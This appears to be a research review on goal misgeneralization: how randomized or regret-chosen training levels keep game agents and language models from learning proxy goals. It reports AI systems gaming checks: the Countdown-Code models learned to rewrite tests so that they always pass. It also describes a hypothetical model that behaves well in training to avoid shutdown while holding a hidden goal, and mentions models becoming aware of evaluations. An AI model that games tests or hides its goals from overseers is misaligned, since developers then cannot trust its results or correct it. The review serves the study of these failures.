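The extra steps that the agent plays without learning don't explain the advantage of the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, at fractions below 0.1%, most of these methods prevented goal misgeneralization better with 200 million steps than ordinary training did with 1,500 million.

Extra dish channels considerably weakened ordinary training, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that the channels made little difference to the regret-based methods, which used distinguishing levels equally often with any number of channels. This makes sense because a mouse that follows the dish has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, whatever made it follow the dish.

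### When the edits can move the cheese

At α = 0, the usual mixture contains no distinguishing levels, so neither prioritized level replay nor the main version of ACCEL can find any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried a version of ACCEL in which the last of the 12 edits moved the cheese to a random square. In Keys and Chests, the last edit instead made either keys or chests scarce, with equal probability. With both regret estimates, this version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization at α = 0.

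The edits supplied random placement, so the agents did not learn the intended goal without it. A designer who knows to write an edit that moves the cheese could raise α instead. The approach is more useful to a designer who doesn't know which feature will become a proxy. That designer could write edits for walls, starting squares, objects and colors, then use the regret estimates to find the changes that make the agent perform poorly.

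In another version of ACCEL, the last edit placed the cheese at random with probability α and otherwise put it back in the corner. At α = 1%, 99% of the edited copies of a distinguishing level would have the cheese in the corner again. This version could create new distinguishing levels, which the main version could not, but it still did worse. Copying the rare levels already in the buffer evidently helped more than occasionally creating new ones.

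### A poor estimate can make things worse

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the small number of chests in distinguishing levels. A mouse is unlikely to open all three chests by chance, so its best return so far is often far below the best possible.

An invented example shows how this misleads the chooser:

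| Level | Chests opened on average | Most opened so far | Most possible | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table ignores discounting. The program ranks the ordinary level higher, although the mouse has much more to learn from the other one. ACCEL then fills the buffer with edited copies of ordinary levels, which makes the error worse. Prioritized level replay uses the same estimate but was affected less, apparently because it can't make edited copies of the levels it wrongly favors.

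Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the return possible in each level. This resembles Dennis and colleagues' original method, where a second agent plays the same levels and the chooser looks for levels where the second agent beats the first. But relying on the second agent can also lead to poor choices. In a car-racing game, Jiang and colleagues found that this method often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

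### Choosing levels by low return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested choosers that selected levels for low return instead of high regret, using the same replay and editing methods. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of buffer levels for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. When all the levels were randomized, the share was around 50%.

The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, so this was a capability failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the main cause is that the choosers found levels where the agent never got any reward and so had nothing to learn from. These would include unsolvable levels and solvable ones that were too hard for a beginner. Regret-based choosers quickly dropped the unsolvable levels, where regret is always zero.

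### Learning from random placements without rewards

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in the rare levels. Armstrong and colleagues instead let their CoinRun agent see levels with randomly placed coins without telling it when it had earned a reward. Their method, ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"), looks for several reward rules that fit the training levels equally well. ACE is proprietary, and Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman worked at Aligned AI, the company developing it, so they had a commercial interest in a good result. They describe what ACE produces, but not in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

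The agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate rules, one that rewards reaching the right-hand end and one that rewards getting the coin.

To find out which rule was right, the researchers had a person choose between two images, each showing a situation that one of the rules scored highly. This choice provided one bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen rule instead of the game's reward. The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that got no human help and maximized the average of the two rules.

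| Agent | Coins collected in randomized levels |
|---|---|
| Scripted character that runs and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent, coin always at the end in training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the scripted character by only 3.63 percentage points, which Armstrong and colleagues plausibly attribute to its skill at dodging obstacles. They describe ACE's lead of 16.20 points over the scripted character as a more than fourfold improvement. But the ACE agent had learned to dodge obstacles too, so the standard agent is a fairer baseline. Compared with that agent, ACE gained 12.57 points, out of a possible 40.87:

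(71.70 − 59.13) / (100 − 59.13) ≈ 31%.

The ACE agent went for the coin in roughly 30% of the levels where the standard agent would have missed it, and the prudent agent did so in about 15%. The trained agents were tested on 50,000 levels, so these differences are far too large to come from the choice of levels, though another training run might score differently. ACE still did not meet the lenient standard of going for the coin in more than half of the levels, so it did not solve the problem, despite the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*.

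The modest score may be due to the short final stage of training, which lasted 100,000 steps compared with 200 million before it. The selected rule may also have been an imperfect stand-in for getting the coin. Training another agent for the same number of steps with the game's true reward would distinguish between these explanations. If that agent also collected about 72% of the coins, the rule was good enough and the agent needed more practice.

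## Does a small amount of randomization protect agents outside these games?

The game results suggest a hopeful argument about AI systems in general:

1. Placing the coin randomly in a few percent of CoinRun levels mostly stopped agents from running past it.
2. Developers can vary the training of other systems just as cheaply.
3. Proxy goals are therefore cheap to prevent.

Randomization only partly succeeded in CoinRun, and agents in two of the maze games needed about 10%, but even 10% would be a small amount for a reliable remedy. The argument is weaker when it assumes that other systems are like the games. In the games, the researchers knew which proxy to expect, the reward stayed correct wherever the object went, each game had one planned proxy, and the program could generate any levels they wanted. A developer of another system may have none of these advantages.

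### Knowing what to vary

A developer who hasn't noticed that the coin always lies next to the end wall has no reason to move it. Langosco and colleagues knew about that coincidence, but Shah and colleagues describe a proxy that nobody had planned. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still followed and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties.

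In another of their games, the agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step ones. More variety solved the problem, but the developer had to think of varying the length of the episodes rather than an object in the game.

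Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data as a natural remedy, citing their own CoinRun result, but they think a core difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of diversity. Developers have missed some kinds even in image classification. One program for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another, for detecting pneumonia, relied partly on which hospital an X-ray came from. It is easy to photograph harmless moles next to a ruler, but developers would do so only if they suspected that the ruler affected the program's results.

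A developer can vary many features without knowing which of them matter and use a level chooser to find the ones that cause trouble, but the relevant feature must be among those varied. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that the developer knows the proxy or can recognize levels that distinguish it from the intended goal.

A language model could help draw up that list. In *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't require. It also writes a true-or-false test for each pattern, so that a program can find the texts that contain it. The method then edits texts to check whether each pattern affects the classifier. An agent's proxy may be harder to find this way if it only shows up over a long series of actions.

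Another approach uses what a model learned before its final training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that a misleading pattern has low probability under the pretrained model, because the two features that occur together in the new data did not occur together in the much broader earlier data. The game agents started from random weights, so they had no earlier training to draw on. The assumption fails for patterns that were already common in the earlier data, and these may be the ones a developer is least likely to notice.

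### Is the reward right in unusual situations?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels have a reliable reward. They suggest that future work treat the true goal in those levels as uncertain.

For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward models also learn proxies. *DynaCF* (2026) lists answer length, formatting and confident wording among the features they favor, and notes that training another model against such a reward can amplify the bias. Suppose a developer tries to teach a language model that length doesn't matter by adding examples where a short answer is right and a long one is wrong. If the reward model prefers the long answers, the new examples teach the language model to favor length.

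A simple calculation shows what this does to the benefit of varied training. Let α be the share of distinguishing examples, and suppose the reward favors the intended goal in a share r of them and the proxy in the rest. The average advantage of pursuing the intended goal is then

αr − α(1 − r) = α(2r − 1).

With α = 10%, the advantage is 0.10 if the reward is always right, 0.05 if it is right three quarters of the time, and zero if it is right half the time. If it is right less than half the time, adding distinguishing examples strengthens the proxy.

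Shah and colleagues discuss a case that may have been similar. InstructGPT, an early chatbot that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It might have learned to be informative from harmless questions, where informative answers were also the intended ones. Harmful questions would have distinguished informative answers from intended ones, but one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for those questions were quite noisy because some raters preferred the harmful answers. Shah and colleagues therefore leave open whether this was goal misgeneralization or a faulty reward.

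A small share of bad examples can also teach a model to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models arithmetic puzzles, each with a program and a test file. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The models first learned from about 15,600 sample solutions by a stronger model, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were cheats. They then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the test. One model cheated on 96% of puzzles after this training, though it had not learned to cheat when trained without the samples. Another, Llama 3.1-8B, hardly cheated at all.

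The 1.2% did not have this effect alone, because training then rewarded every successful cheat. When Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 samples with 5, 10 or 20% cheats, larger shares made smaller models start cheating earlier. In two of the three models, cheating also leveled off at a lower rate with 5% cheats (19% and 40%) than with the larger shares (45 to 52%). If a few percent of good examples can change what a model pursues, developers should expect that a few percent of bad examples sometimes can too.

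### One planned proxy or many?

Suppose a developer can afford to make 10% of 100,000 training levels unusual, and each unusual level separates only one proxy from the intended goal. With k proxies to rule out, each gets a share of 10%/k:

| Number of proxies | Share of levels for each | Levels for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 2% | 2,000 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100 |

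The table may even be too optimistic, because an agent can combine proxies. Suppose three cues normally point to the object, and the agent goes wherever at least two of them point. If the designer makes each cue wrong in 2% of levels, the result depends on whether the cues are wrong in the same levels:

| How the designer varies the cues | Failures of an agent that follows one cue | Failures of an agent that follows the majority |
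|---|---|---|
| Only one cue is wrong in any level | 2% | 0% |
| Each cue is wrong independently of the others | 2% | 0.12% |
| All three are wrong in the same levels | 2% | 2% |

If only one cue is wrong at a time, an agent that follows the majority of cues never loses reward, so training does not push it to learn the intended goal. Such an agent is at least plausible, since the maze network seems to add up several signals when it picks a direction.

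This suggests changing many features in the same level. In the games, moving the coin is enough to separate it from the end wall, the right-hand side and the end of the level, which rules out both "run right" and "run to the wall". Chatbot developers have no single change that separates helpfulness from length, politeness, confidence and agreement with the user. They could change all of these at once, but they would need to have thought of each one.

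*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that a reasoning model switched from one superficial cue to another during safety training meant to stop it from relying on such cues. In the first 40 steps, suppressing the model's reliance on particular words made it rely more on formatting. The shift was temporary because the method also included a component aimed at formatting, which then brought that reliance 42.9% below the level of ordinary training.

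Researchers don't yet know how many proxies a developer should expect. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of the features that never change in training lead to goal misgeneralization when they change in the test. If the fraction is tiny, the table above is too pessimistic. The existing examples can't be used to estimate it, because researchers designed many of them to produce misgeneralization.

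### Situations that nobody can stage

Some features stay the same throughout training because no one can change them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always chose restaurants, so the assistant may have learned to book restaurants rather than follow her preferences. Other fixed features include the absence of a major world war and, in rich countries, cheap clean water. A developer can describe a pandemic in a training example but can't reproduce everything a pandemic changes. OpenAI notes that as people use AI more widely, it becomes harder to train a model to be aligned in every situation it will encounter.

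Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once they have been found. They argue that simulators and learned models of the world already cover a very wide range of situations. They concede that if every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the designer may need a different approach, such as an agent that asks for help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that fits two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

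A system that can recognize training poses a special problem. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an undesired goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it acts on that goal. It behaves just like the intended model throughout training, so a staged situation can distinguish the two only if the model believes the situation is real. In a LessWrong discussion, *broadening the training set for alignment*, one participant objected that developers had already tried training on important situations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that this had made the model more aware of being evaluated. That is one person's reading of the case, but it describes how more variety could backfire by teaching the model what staged situations look like.

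The most hopeful answer is that developers may not need to recreate the situations that matter during training. CoinRun agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level went for coins everywhere, and there is some similar evidence for language models. Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of chats in which it advised users on ethical dilemmas. Misconduct then fell to zero in a test where the model itself faced a dilemma and could act on it with software tools, which the chats had not included. *SIGMA* (2026) trained models only on single exchanges about dilemmas and found that they behaved more safely in long, multi-step tasks. Anthropic has also proposed training a model on documents that explain the principles behind its intended behavior, arguing that examples alone don't settle how it should generalize.

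These results show that good behavior can carry over to a very different format, but because the tests were staged, they can't show that it carries over to situations nobody can stage.

Training on varied examples in one area can also leave a proxy in place elsewhere. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar built a language-model version of the fixed coin in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems where the correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options in the test. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the answers right, compared with 82% without the misleading pattern. Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway, so they had not simply lost the ability to do math.

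Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps on problems with shuffled options. This helped some models much more than others, and it helped less outside math. In two training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management. Before the additional training, when asked a separate question about careers, the model chose to earn money by killing people 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. Afterward, it still did so 70% of the time when it was option A. The evidence outside math is thin, since it comes from 50 questions and one career prompt. Models trained on shuffled options from the start did not learn to favor A, so it may be much easier to prevent a proxy with varied examples than to remove it later.

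### How many unusual examples do language models need?

Mishra and colleagues compared only two kinds of training, one with the correct answer always at A and one with its position shuffled, so their experiment doesn't show how much shuffling is enough. Other researchers have varied the share of unusual examples, but their experiments measure narrower effects, and none measures how many such examples a language model needs before it stops pursuing a broad proxy goal, such as pleasing the user.

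The closest comparison with the games is an experiment on agents that can search the web or run Python code. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 math problems, for which it isn't. They attached an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as an instruction to put the final answer between certain tags. When they later attached the same cue to math problems, the agent often searched the web unnecessarily.

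They then varied how reliably the cue coincided with searching. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the agent searched on math problems with the cue than on the same problems without it. DeepMath problems are hard, and GSM8K problems are at grade-school level.

| Share of cued training questions that went with searching | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
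| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The habit nearly disappeared when the cue misled the agent in 30% of cued questions instead of 20%. An agent trained without cues also searched up to 1.8 points more often when the cue was present, so the small values in the lower rows probably aren't evidence of the habit. Yang and colleagues did one training run per setting and left open whether the threshold holds for other cues or longer training.

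The percentages don't correspond to the randomized fraction in the games, because they count only questions with the cue. The penalty for following the proxy was also weaker, because an agent that searches needlessly can ignore what it finds and still answer correctly, whereas a mouse that goes to the wrong place gets no cheese. When Yang and colleagues deducted 0.5 from the reward for every search that another language model judged unnecessary, the extra searches fell to almost zero, even with a perfectly reliable cue. The judge didn't need information about the cue. A better reward may therefore work without any unusual examples when a developer can check the agent's decision directly.

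Two older studies show how much the required share can vary. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model used for analyzing text, to sort sentences into two classes. Two rules fit nearly all the examples, a grammatical one and a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a". The researchers replaced 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 1% of the examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The share needed fell as the model read more text beforehand:

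| Words read in pretraining | Share at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No complete switch even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, used PPO, the method behind most of the game agents, to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews. They rewarded positive continuations if the prompt had a certain feature and negative ones otherwise. A second, irrelevant feature usually appeared along with the first. To do well when only the irrelevant feature was present, the model needed counterexamples to this pattern in 1% of its training data in one task, 5% in another and 50% in a third. It needed more when the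 intended feature was harder to detect than the irrelevant one.

A model that did well on that kind of prompt had not always learned the intended rule. The counterexamples all had the irrelevant feature without the intended one. Training never included prompts with only the intended feature, and on those, more counterexamples clearly helped in only one task. Cruz and colleagues suggest that in the other tasks the model may have learned to treat each kind of training prompt separately. A developer would therefore have to choose the right kinds of counterexample as well as the right number.

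Other studies varied the strength of a misleading pattern without looking for a threshold. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training data with the pattern in 10% or 90% of examples, using three training methods and nine datasets. Accuracy often fell at 90%, but sometimes stayed the same or rose. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that stronger patterns made models worse at recalling facts and less likely to decline questions they could not answer.

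RoBERTa needed fewer unusual examples after more pretraining, but this may not hold for more capable models in general. Yang and colleagues' agent picked up a misleading cue only for searching, which it learned to use well, and not for running Python code on math problems, where it barely improved. A model that seems free of proxies may simply not have learned the task yet. In the multiple-choice experiment, the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut of choosing option A. Llama 3.1-8B adopted it almost completely, even though it is larger than Qwen2.5-7B, which largely did not.
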